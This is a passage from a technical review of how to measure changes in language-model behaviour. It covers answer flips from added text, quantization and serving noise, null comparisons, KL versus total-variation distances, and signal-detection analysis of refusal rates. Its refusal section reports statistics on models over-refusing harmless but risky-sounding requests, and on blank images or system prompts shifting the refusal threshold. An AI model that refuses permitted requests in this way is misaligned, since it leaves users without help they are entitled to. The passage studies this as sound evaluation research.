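- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

Both measures are above zero even if the text has no effect. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may get it right in 9 of 20 runs in one condition and 12 in the other. Taking absolute values makes all such differences positive, and selecting the worst tenth favors questions that did badly by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues drew both conditions at random from the runs without added text, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the average result from the measured value. The table shows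 results for four models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability, raw | Instability, corrected | Worst tail, raw | Worst tail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 35.2 | 21.4 |

About half of GPT-5.5's raw scores were noise, but much of the effect remained after correcting for noise. GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change, yet its success rate on the worst tenth of questions fell by nearly 20 points. The largest corrected drop was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, where overall accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

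Subtracting the average noise is only approximate, because random variation inflates |Δᵢ| less for questions with a large true change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also picked the worst tenth of questions using half of the runs and measured their drop on the other half, which removes the bias from selecting questions that did badly by chance. On MMLU-Pro, this gave slightly larger drops than the subtraction for all eight models, including a drop of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4.

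The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, each model's changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between halves of the runs, but the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. A list of fragile questions from one model is therefore of little use for testing another.

A model's uncertainty about a question predicted the size of the change but not its direction. The rank correlation between uncertainty and size was 0.66 when both were measured on the same runs and 0.21 when they were measured on separate runs, so much of the apparent link came from shared noise. More computation helped. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 had an instability of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and a worst-tail drop of 6.4.

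### Flips from the serving system

Rounding differences alone can change answers, so it is also a mistake to attribute every flip to whatever the tester changed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was up to 9% with 16-bit numbers and almost zero with 32-bit numbers.

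Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured several of these sources alongside quantization. They used Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models choose one option from a fixed list, for example to classify the purpose of a customer's message. They made the same 2,400 decisions after a server restart, with a different engine (the software that runs the model), with eight requests processed at a time instead of one, or with a different kernel (a low-level routine that performs part of the calculation). The table gives the number of flips, with a range where there were several comparisons.

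| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same settings | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Engine | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Every 4-bit effect was clearly larger than the effect of any other source. At 8 bits, the conclusion can depend on the choice of null. The mildest 8-bit format flipped 21 of Clef-flash's decisions. Restarting the original model in the same engine flipped none, so restart noise does not explain those 21 flips. The noisiest restart flipped almost as many decisions, 20, but it involved a 4-bit copy in a different engine.

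As in other tests of quantization, the flips were concentrated on questions where the original model was unsure. Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the full set of 31,275 questions. These questions accounted for all the flips from the mildest 8-bit format and 86% of those from the harshest 4-bit format. A tester who measures the noise floor (the flip rate with no relevant change) on easy questions will therefore underestimate it for hard ones.

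In the full set, one 4-bit copy of Clef changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The losses and gains nearly cancelled, leaving a net loss of six questions, or 0.02 points of accuracy.

These noise floors come from one machine and two related models, and most were measured from a single pair of runs. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's noisiest 4-bit copy a third time, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. A tester with only the first pair would have estimated the noise at less than a fifth of the level in the other two.

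### Building a null comparison

A null comparison repeats the measurement without the change being tested. Ideally, it includes every incidental difference between the two conditions of the real test. For example, if a quantized copy runs in a new engine, the null comparison should run the original model in both the old engine and the new one.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) shows how an incomplete null can mislead. Rane tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,380 graded questions, switching on one at a time seven speed-up features that would not alter the output if computers did exact arithmetic. Each feature changed the correctness of 1.47–1.78% of answers. Restarting the server changed 1.38%, and three of the features changed significantly more than that. But sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.72%, and no feature changed significantly more than that. Storing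 the model's cache of earlier tokens in 8 bits changed 3.36%, well above both baselines.

Estimating the null also takes several runs. Pairs of Rane's three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the null, the third restart failed the test even though the model had not changed. Rane recommends at least three reference runs.

With these runs in hand, the excess flip rate can be computed as follows:

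1. For each question, find the share of reference runs whose outcome differs from that of the changed model.
2. Find the share of pairs of reference runs that differ from each other on the same question.
3. Subtract the second share from the first, and average over all questions.

Suppose two of three reference runs get a question right, and the third run and the changed model get it wrong. The changed model differs from two of the three reference runs, and two of the three pairs of reference runs also differ, so the question adds nothing to the excess. If all three reference runs had been right, the question would have added one full flip.

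Recomputing the excess on many random resamples of the questions gives a confidence interval. If a test includes several paraphrases of each question, the resampling should keep them together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Rane allows an excess of 0.5 points. A change passes if the interval's upper bound is at or below this limit, fails if the lower bound is above it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Even with 3,380 questions, five of the seven harmless features were inconclusive.

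The excess over the reordering floor can understate how many answers a change affected. Rane repeated the tests with kernels that do each request's calculations in the same order whatever else the processor is doing. With these kernels, which were about 4% slower, all restarts, reorderings and speed-up features reproduced the original text exactly. The 8-bit cache still changed 3.91% of outcomes, compared with an excess of only 1.65 percentage points in the ordinary setting.

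The noise model explains part of this gap. If noise and quantization move margins independently, their variances add. Where margins are evenly spread near zero, flip rates are proportional to the standard deviation, so it is the squares of the flip rates that add:

(total rate)² ≈ (noise rate)² + (effect of the change)²

With a total of 3.36% and a noise rate of 1.72%, the effect comes to about 2.9%. This is closer to the measured 3.91% than the result of simple subtraction, but still too low. The excess is better for testing whether the change had any effect beyond noise than for estimating the size of that effect.

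McNemar's test cannot replace this comparison because it only tests whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. Compared with one reference run, the 8-bit cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.93. This is no evidence that accuracy fell, even though the flip test shows that behaviour changed.

When a model samples its answers, repeated baseline runs can be used to estimate how many answers change by chance, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness of the answers from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the first. Other tests need different null comparisons, such as an 8-bit copy of the model in a study of refusals, or the same conversation without the user's objection in a study of pressure.

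A null result means little unless the test could have detected a real effect. Rane therefore included a positive control, 8-bit weights, which were already known to affect the output, and the test detected the effect. Fixing the tolerance before seeing the results prevents a tester from choosing one that gives the desired verdict.

Measures without a cut-off also need a null. Kasa and Kasa (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied how the server grouped the inputs. With 32-bit numbers, no labels changed. With 16-bit numbers, regrouping alone shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Even a large shift in a model's probabilities can therefore come from the serving system.

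## Measuring change in the whole output distribution

Unlike a flip count, a distance between output distributions measures every shift in probability, including shifts that leave all the answers the same. Studies of compressed models usually report the KL divergence, and a few report total variation. These two distances respond differently to the size of a change, so a reader who compares KL figures from different reports and picks the compressed model with the lower figure will sometimes pick the one that changed more answers.

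### Three distances

Let P be the original model's distribution over the next token and Q the changed model's, with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ for token i. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between two token distributions, P and Q, is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn P into Q. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no token has a positive probability in both.

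The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, weighting each token by P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is also zero only for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit. If Q gives a probability of zero to a token that P can produce, the divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

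JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

This is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69 nats, or 1 with logarithms to base 2.

Suppose a model is evenly split between two options, and some change moves it to 55/45 or to 60/40.

| New split | Total variation | KL (nats) | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.0204 | 0.0051 |

For small shifts, doubling the shift doubles total variation and roughly quadruples the two divergences. This is because the two options' log ratios have opposite signs and nearly cancel, leaving a remainder that grows with the square of the shift. For a shift of δ from an even split, the remainder is about 2δ².

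All three distances put the two yes/no items from the first section in a sensible order, with the larger change in the confident item. That item's margin fell from +4 to +0.5 without a flip, which gives a total variation of 0.36 and a KL of 0.39. The nearly undecided item, which did flip, has a total variation of 0.05 and a KL of 0.0050.

KL changes when P and Q are swapped. With the original model as the fixed reference P, KL(P ‖ Q) is the forward divergence and KL(Q ‖ P) the reverse, in the terminology of *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026). The two can move in opposite directions when quantization has changed the most likely token and the quantized model's temperature is then lowered, which concentrates probability on the new top token. The forward divergence rises because the original's top token loses probability, while the reverse divergence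 falls because tokens that are very unlikely under the original lose probability too. *TempQuant* (2026) searched for the sampling settings that brought a 3-bit model closest to the original at a temperature of 1. The best temperature was 1.22 under the forward divergence and 0.15 under the reverse, the latter combined with a rule that drops the least likely tokens. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without its direction. All KL figures below are forward.

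### Scoring both models on the same text

A distance compares two predictions for the same context. If each model writes its own reply, their contexts differ after the first token on which the replies disagree. Testers avoid this with teacher forcing, in which they fix a text in advance and have both models predict each token from the tokens before it. If the fixed reply begins "Your refund will", both models predict the fourth word from those three, even if the compressed model would have opened with "We".

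The tester then averages the distance over all positions in the text. The flip rate under teacher forcing is the share of positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ. Neither figure measures how one changed token would alter the rest of a freely written reply. With a flip rate of 3% per token, more than 3% of replies can change, because a long reply has many positions where the models could diverge.

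### How distance converts into flips

Felicio measured how these distances relate to flips, using the 802 altered copies from the first section, which were made from models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered in nine ways, including several methods of quantization, deleting weights or whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. The five corpora (bodies of text) came from school maths problems, English exam questions, a mixture of maths problems with exam questions in Portuguese translation, and two sets of encyclopedia text, one continued by the models and one left as written.

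The ratio of the share of leading tokens that flipped to the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and it fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of the leading tokens changed, and no constant has to be fitted. The share of flips grew approximately as the square root of KL, so quadrupling KL about doubles the flips. But the factor multiplying the square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and corpora, so at a KL of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens could have flipped.

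The square root also makes improvements look larger in KL than in flips. Some developers train a model with simulated rounding so that it tolerates quantization better. For the Gemma 3 models, this cut the KL to 29–57% of its level under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but it cut the flip rate only to 55–77% of its level.

Average total variation is close to the share of items that flip. To see why, consider yes/no items whose margins are spread evenly, with a share f of the items per unit of margin. If every margin moves by a small amount Δ, the items within Δ of zero on one side flip, and they make up a share f × Δ. Each item's probability of "yes", p, moves by about p(1 − p) × Δ. The area under p(1 − p), plotted against the margin, is exactly 1, so the average total variation is also f × Δ.

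Real distributions differ from this in two ways. Larger margins are rarer, which lowers total variation relative to flips, and the probabilities of tokens outside the top two also change, which raises it. According to Felicio, these effects largely offset each other because both are strongest where the model is uncertain. Simulated noise of equal size on every logit reproduced the measured ratio to within about 4%.

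The calculation doesn't work for a change that mainly shrinks margins. Khan and Tiwari's layer deletions left most probabilities far too close to even but flipped few decisions, so the total variation must have been many times the flip rate.

### Why KL figures from different texts don't compare

The ratio between flips and the square root of KL varies mainly because KL is averaged over tokens before the root is taken. Suppose two compressed models are each scored on 100 tokens. The first differs from its original by 0.01 nats at every token. The second differs by 1 nat at one token and not at all at the other 99. Both have an average KL of 0.01 nats.

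In Felicio's data, the total variation at a token was typically about 0.47 times the square root of its KL. For the first model, that gives 0.047 at every token, or about five expected flips in 100. The second model can have at most one flip, because it makes the same predictions as its original at the other 99 tokens. Averaging the square roots gives 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, so taking the root before averaging preserves the difference between them.

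Maths solutions resemble the second case, since most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence comes from a few. Ordinary prose is closer to the first case. Felicio divided the average of the roots by the root of the average, which gives 1 when all tokens have the same divergence and a smaller number when a few tokens dominate. This ratio was 0.38 on the maths problems and 0.75 on the encyclopedia text, and these differences accounted for 70% of the variation in the factor.

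The practical cost appears when someone compares two compressed models. Among pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, Felicio counted how often the copy with the smaller distance had more flips:

| Pairs of copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
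| Different models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a good way to rank compressed copies of one model on one text. It becomes unreliable when the numbers come from separate reports, which is often where people choosing among published copies find them. When both models are available, counting flips takes no more work than computing a distance, and Felicio recommends it instead.

### What total variation guarantees

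Flips and total variation are nearly equal empirically, but Felicio also proves a lower bound on total variation when a flip occurs. Suppose the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by δ in probability, and another token overtakes it. The leader's loss and the rival's gain must add up to at least δ. Neither can exceed the total variation at that position, so the total variation must be at least δ/2.

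Averaged over a text, this gives, for any gap h,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × TV / h

where F(h) is the share of positions with a gap below h. The first term allows for every one of these positions to flip. The second limits how many of the others have enough total variation to flip.

The bound is loose. Suppose the average total variation is 0.03 and F(h) is 0.25h, so that 5% of positions have a gap below 0.2. The best choice of h is about 0.49, which gives a bound of 24%, whereas the usual ratio predicts about 3%. A change would reach the bound only if it gave each position it flips just enough total variation to flip it and left the distribution unchanged at every other position. Real compression spreads its effects across positions regardless of their gaps. In Felicio's data, the flip rate was typically 16% of the bound.

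### Predictions that failed

Felicio registered predictions before running two further tests. The first used a new corpus of Python programs and eight of the original models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight, although the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29 would have been hard to miss. The square-root relation also held, but three other predictions about KL did not:

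- All kinds of compression were supposed to lie within 5.5% of one curve relating KL to flips. This failed in all eight models. It was a harsh criterion, since only 38% of the original data would have met it.
- The factor between flips and the root of KL was supposed to be predictable to within 15% from how unevenly the divergence was spread. This failed in five models.
- The token-by-token conversion from KL to total variation was supposed to stay in its earlier range. This failed in four.

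The second test used three new models and added real low-precision software to the simulated compression. Total variation failed some of its predictions here too. On code, the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B, below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used each model's conversion on one corpus to predict its flips on another. The typical error was 34–53% with KL and 9.5–15.6% with total variation, which exceeded the registered 10% limit for one model. Total variation therefore gives a usable estimate on unfamiliar text, but KL does not. The tests don't cover 8-bit floating-point weights, because most of those runs produced invalid numbers.

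### Exact ties

Most flips at the smallest changes come from exact ties between the top logits, caused by rounding in the 16-bit format bfloat16. This format keeps about eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of 0.125. True logits of 20.03 and 19.97 both become 20. The decoder then breaks the tie arbitrarily, and almost any disturbance can reverse the choice while barely changing the probabilities.

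Felicio found exact ties in 0.15% to 6.2% of steps, depending on the model and corpus. Ties also distort estimates of the density of margins near zero, because no margins fall between an exact tie and the grid's smallest increment. With bfloat16 logits, 50 of 54 such estimates were negative, which is impossible for a density. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers removes the problem.

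*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) shows the effect on whole replies. Speculative decoding with a small draft model should reproduce the larger model's greedy output exactly, but 161 of 2,700 generations differed. All the differences traced back to 47 points in the text. The two leading logits were exactly equal at 25 of these points and at most 0.023 apart at the rest, compared with a typical gap of 3.0. About a third of the altered replies never again matched the original wording for eight tokens in a row. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a similar pattern between two 16-bit formats, which mostly agreed on the two leading tokens but disagreed on their order.

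### Equal distance, unequal harm

A distance from the original model measures fidelity, and a less faithful copy is not necessarily worse. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B on maths problems. One deletes the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also takes into account how active each weight's input usually is. At the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate, accuracy fell by 33.3 points with the first method and rose by 4.8 points with Wanda.

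Harm can also be hard to see in the probabilities of ordinary text. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that half the rounding error of a 4-bit copy barely changed the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to harmless reference replies, but reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between distance and quality to the same cancellation that kept accuracy stable despite flips in the tests by Dutta and colleagues. It splits flips into gains (from wrong to right) and losses (from right to wrong). The distance can track the sum of gains and losses very well and still be a poor measure of the difference between them, which determines the change in score.

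Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 published quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on benchmarks of coding, maths, tool use and instruction following. Across all copies, those with higher KL divergence tended to have lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

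| Rank correlation of KL with | Qwen, 17 closest copies | Devstral, 16 closest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Gains plus losses | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| Gains as a share of both | −0.14 | −0.41 |

The highest-scoring Qwen copy had about six times the KL of the copy closest to the original. It came from ByteShape, the company where all four researchers work, but KL doesn't clearly rank the other publishers' copies near the original either. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and the share of matching leading tokens did no better than KL. KL also didn't help on single questions. When only one of two copies solved a coding problem, it was the copy with the lower KL for that problem 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

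The correlation of 0.00 is weaker evidence than it seems. Nikolić and colleagues defined "close" as a KL below which the correlation was not significant, so the result follows partly from the definition. They repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But these copies have almost equal scores, which leaves little to predict and would weaken any correlation. With only 17 copies of Qwen, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so a moderate relationship could exist. Even so, KL is not a reliable way to choose among these copies.

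KL remains useful for finding badly damaged copies. Among the more heavily compressed copies, its correlation with the score was strong in both families, at −0.80 and −0.94. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models kept their accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01, and that accuracy fell roughly linearly above that. That test increased the strength of added noise step by step, so, as expected, accuracy followed KL more closely than in Felicio's comparison of two different methods.

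### When the distance and the answers come from different calculations

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that tests of quantized models should report total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence alongside accuracy. They tested 120 combinations of five models without chat training, four benchmarks and six levels of precision. Both measures generally grew with stronger compression, while accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Two 4-bit versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on exam questions, 32.1% and 32.2%, but their total variations were 0.221 and 0.055.

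Those two versions flipped 2.9% and 2.5% of the answers, however, so a fourfold difference in distance came with hardly any difference in flips. Other results in the study depart much further from Felicio's ratio of about one:

| Model, benchmark and format | Accuracy before and after | Flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, PIQA, 4-bit | 68.9%, 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, BoolQ, 2-bit | 62.2%, 62.2% | 0% | 0.280 |
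| LLaMA-3.1-8B, BoolQ, 2-bit | 44.3%, 62.2% | 72.3% | 0.262 |
| Mistral-7B, CausalBench, 4-bit | 53.7%, 48.9% | 78.5% | 0.030 |

These results are compatible with those of Felicio, who compared the distance and the leading token at the same positions. Qamar and colleagues measured the distance over the whole vocabulary at a single position, directly after the question, but determined the model's answer separately by scoring the full text of each option. Much of the distance can therefore come from tokens unrelated to the answer. LLaMA-3.2-1B answered "True" to every BoolQ question both before and after quantization, so no answer flipped even though more than a quarter of the probability moved.

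The Mistral result is harder to explain. The options may have held little of the probability to begin with. If one answer has a probability of 2% and another 1%, their order can reverse at a total variation of only 0.01. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into answers can never increase either distance. A small distance over the vocabulary therefore guarantees a small change in each answer's probability, but a different answer can still become the most probable.

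The third row also shows that accuracy can mislead. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy rose 18 points at 2 bits because the model apparently switched to answering "True" nearly every time, and 62.2% of the questions have that answer. Counting the "True" answers would reveal this failure, but neither the distance nor the flip rate does. Qamar and colleagues caution that their distances do not establish correctness or safety.

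### Errors in the code that computes KL

Rounding error can make small KL divergences badly wrong. If two probabilities move from 50/50 to 50.01/49.99, the two terms of the sum are about −0.0001 and +0.0001, which nearly cancel and leave a divergence of 0.00000002. A 32-bit logarithm near −0.69, the logarithm of one half, can be off by 0.00000003, which is more than the whole divergence. The computed result may therefore be zero or even negative, although a true KL divergence is never negative.

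Users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, have reported negative KL divergences since 2019. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) systematically tested the library's KL functions in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. On simple distributions whose true divergence was known, most 32-bit results were off by at least 1% once that divergence fell to about 10⁻⁷. With 16-bit numbers, errors of this size appeared at about 10⁻³, which is within the range of divergences between a model and its well-made 8-bit copy.

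Yang and colleagues then measured an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B in 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's standard function understated the average KL by 19% and returned a negative value for 30% of the tokens. With its default averaging, the function returned exactly zero. A second PyTorch function returned infinity for 98% of the tokens because many small probabilities had been rounded to zero.

Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, hides the impossible results but leaves the wrong positive ones in place. Higher precision in the KL function doesn't solve the problem either if its inputs are already rounded. When Yang and colleagues repaired the function but kept the 16-bit probabilities, the values for nearly 99% of the tokens were still off by at least 1%.

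The remedy is to start from the logits and rearrange the sum. Amos, who describes the same errors in forward, reverse and Jensen–Shannon code, adds qᵢ − pᵢ to each term. The total stays the same, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. With sᵢ = log(qᵢ / pᵢ), the divergence becomes

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (exp(sᵢ) − 1 − sᵢ)

No term of this sum can be negative, so nothing cancels. In the example, both terms are about 0.00000001. The code also has to compute each sᵢ from the differences between the logits and use a series for small values, or the cancellation will occur elsewhere. Amos's version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so general-purpose code needs the ordinary formula as a fallback.

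These errors matter little for most 4-bit copies, whose KL was typically around 0.1 in Felicio's data, but they can invalidate a null comparison. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of running the same unmodified model, one of which reused stored results for earlier tokens. In 16-bit arithmetic the true divergence was 0.000018, but PyTorch's standard function returned a negative number nearly six times as large in magnitude. Subtracting this negative value as the noise floor would have increased the apparent effect of the change under test.

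Related errors affect training. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found that a model trained to imitate an identical copy of itself can drift away from that copy, because rounding produces a correction when none is needed. Yang and colleagues saw the same drift, but found no measurable effect when the two models differed slightly at the start, as a quantized copy and its original do.

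## Refusal rates and the threshold for refusing

A model may start refusing more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them apart from harmless ones, or because it has become readier to refuse requests of any kind. Testers can separate these two explanations, at least approximately, by also measuring the refusal rate on harmless requests.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The usual method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals. Applied to refusals, the theory assumes that every request gives the model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold k. It also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmless and harmful requests, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and a higher mean, d′, for harmful ones.

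Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k), where Φ is the normal probability function from the second section. With z as the inverse of Φ, the two rates give

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. At c = 0, the model refuses harmless requests as often as it answers harmful ones. At a lower c, it refuses more requests of both kinds.

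Suppose a developer updates a model, and H rises from 95% to 98%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Update with more refusals of both kinds | 98% | 20% | 2.90 | −0.61 |
| Update with better separation | 98% | 10% | 3.34 | −0.39 |

Both updates raise H, so both look safer if F is ignored. But if F has doubled to 20%, d′ has stayed near 2.9, which means that only the threshold has moved and the model is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Among 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the updated model would refuse 3 more harmful requests and 990 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that exchange if the harmful requests were dangerous enough.

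### System prompts and blank images

A system prompt contains an operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether such instructions change d′ or c. They wrote eight families of system prompts, with instructions such as to answer directly when possible, to refuse requests that might enable harm, or to ask about unclear intentions. They gave 13 models the same requests under each family.

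In all 13 models, c was lower under the prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this drop in c would raise H from 74% to 82% and F from 4% to 7%. The prompts had less effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under the prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under those that stressed evidence. After allowing for the other factors, the family of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d′. More detailed instructions also lowered c without reliably raising d′. The ten open models each responded to 850 requests, but the three proprietary models each responded to only 28–30, so their estimates are rough.

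Even a blank image can move the threshold. Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 vision-language models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly shifted c in 17 of the 22 settings, making the models more ready to refuse in 10 and less ready in 7. The table shows the rates before and after the image was added for four examples.

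| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

The changes in Gemma and LLaVA were almost entirely shifts of the threshold, in opposite directions. Qwen refused 34 percentage points more of the harmless requests and separated them less well from the harmful ones than before, although its results on harmful requests alone would suggest it had become safer. LLaVA and Pixtral both refused about half as many harmful requests as before. LLaVA became less ready to refuse any request, while Pixtral refused about as many harmless requests as before but became less sensitive to the difference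 between harmful and harmless ones.

The shift in c was larger than the change in d′ in 16 of the 22 settings. The image clearly changed d′ in half of the settings, lowering it in 8 and raising it in 3, so it didn't affect only the threshold. A check that didn't assume normal distributions gave similar results. In all 14 settings where refusals clearly changed on both sets of requests, the two changes were in the same direction.

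Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the white image. Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible. Zhang and colleagues also looked for the point inside the model where the image acts. Refusals shifted even when the image came after the request, although a language model processes its input from left to right, so the image could not have changed how the model processed the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers measured the average change that the image caused in the model's internal state at the last input token, then added that change to the internal state for requests without an image. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. These results suggest that the image acts on the final decision to refuse, but they leave open whether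 it also alters the model's assessment of harm.

### Assumptions behind the two numbers

Small changes in a refusal rate near 0% or 100% can have large effects on d′ and c, because z grows without limit as the rate approaches either extreme. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make d′ and c infinite, so testers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. Even with this correction, d′ and c remain sensitive to small changes near the extremes. One of Zhang and colleagues' models refused 98.6% of the harmful requests without the image and 98.9% with it, a difference of two requests out of 655. That difference changed z(H) by about 0.09, as much as a 3.6-point change would at a refusal rate of 50%.

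The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. If it varies 25% more among the harmful ones, lowering the threshold by one unit reduces the calculated d′ by 0.2, although neither distribution has moved. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well d′ stays constant when a tester changes only something that should affect the readiness to give a particular answer. In 72 comparisons of models' judgements about texts, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was distinguishable from zero in 28 of them. A small change in d′ alongside a large shift in c is therefore weak evidence about sensitivity. Pixtral's drop of 0.75 is well outside this range.

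The criterion can also shift for reasons that have little to do with caution. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the method to models' decisions about whether to take an action, points out that c includes every bias in the response, such as a preference for the word "yes". In refusal tests, c also depends on the judge. A judge that counts hedged answers as refusals raises both H and F, which lowers c even though the model hasn't changed. The criterion is also not a fixed trait of a model. The values in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* had almost no correlation with the same models' values on three of four other benchmarks.

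Finally, d′ depends on the requests. Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests that sound risky, and the models they tested had d′ values between 0.94 and 2.54 when the requests came without an image. The same models would probably score much higher if the harmless requests were about cooking. Values of d′ are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same two sets of requests.

### Ranking models by refusal rate

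*RefusalBench* shows how a single refusal rate can mislead someone choosing between models. Its biology prompts come in groups of three, 47 in all. Each group repeats the same task with increasingly risky proteins, from a benign human protein to a borderline one to one with possible dual use, such as a toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 18 frontier models and one open-weight control.

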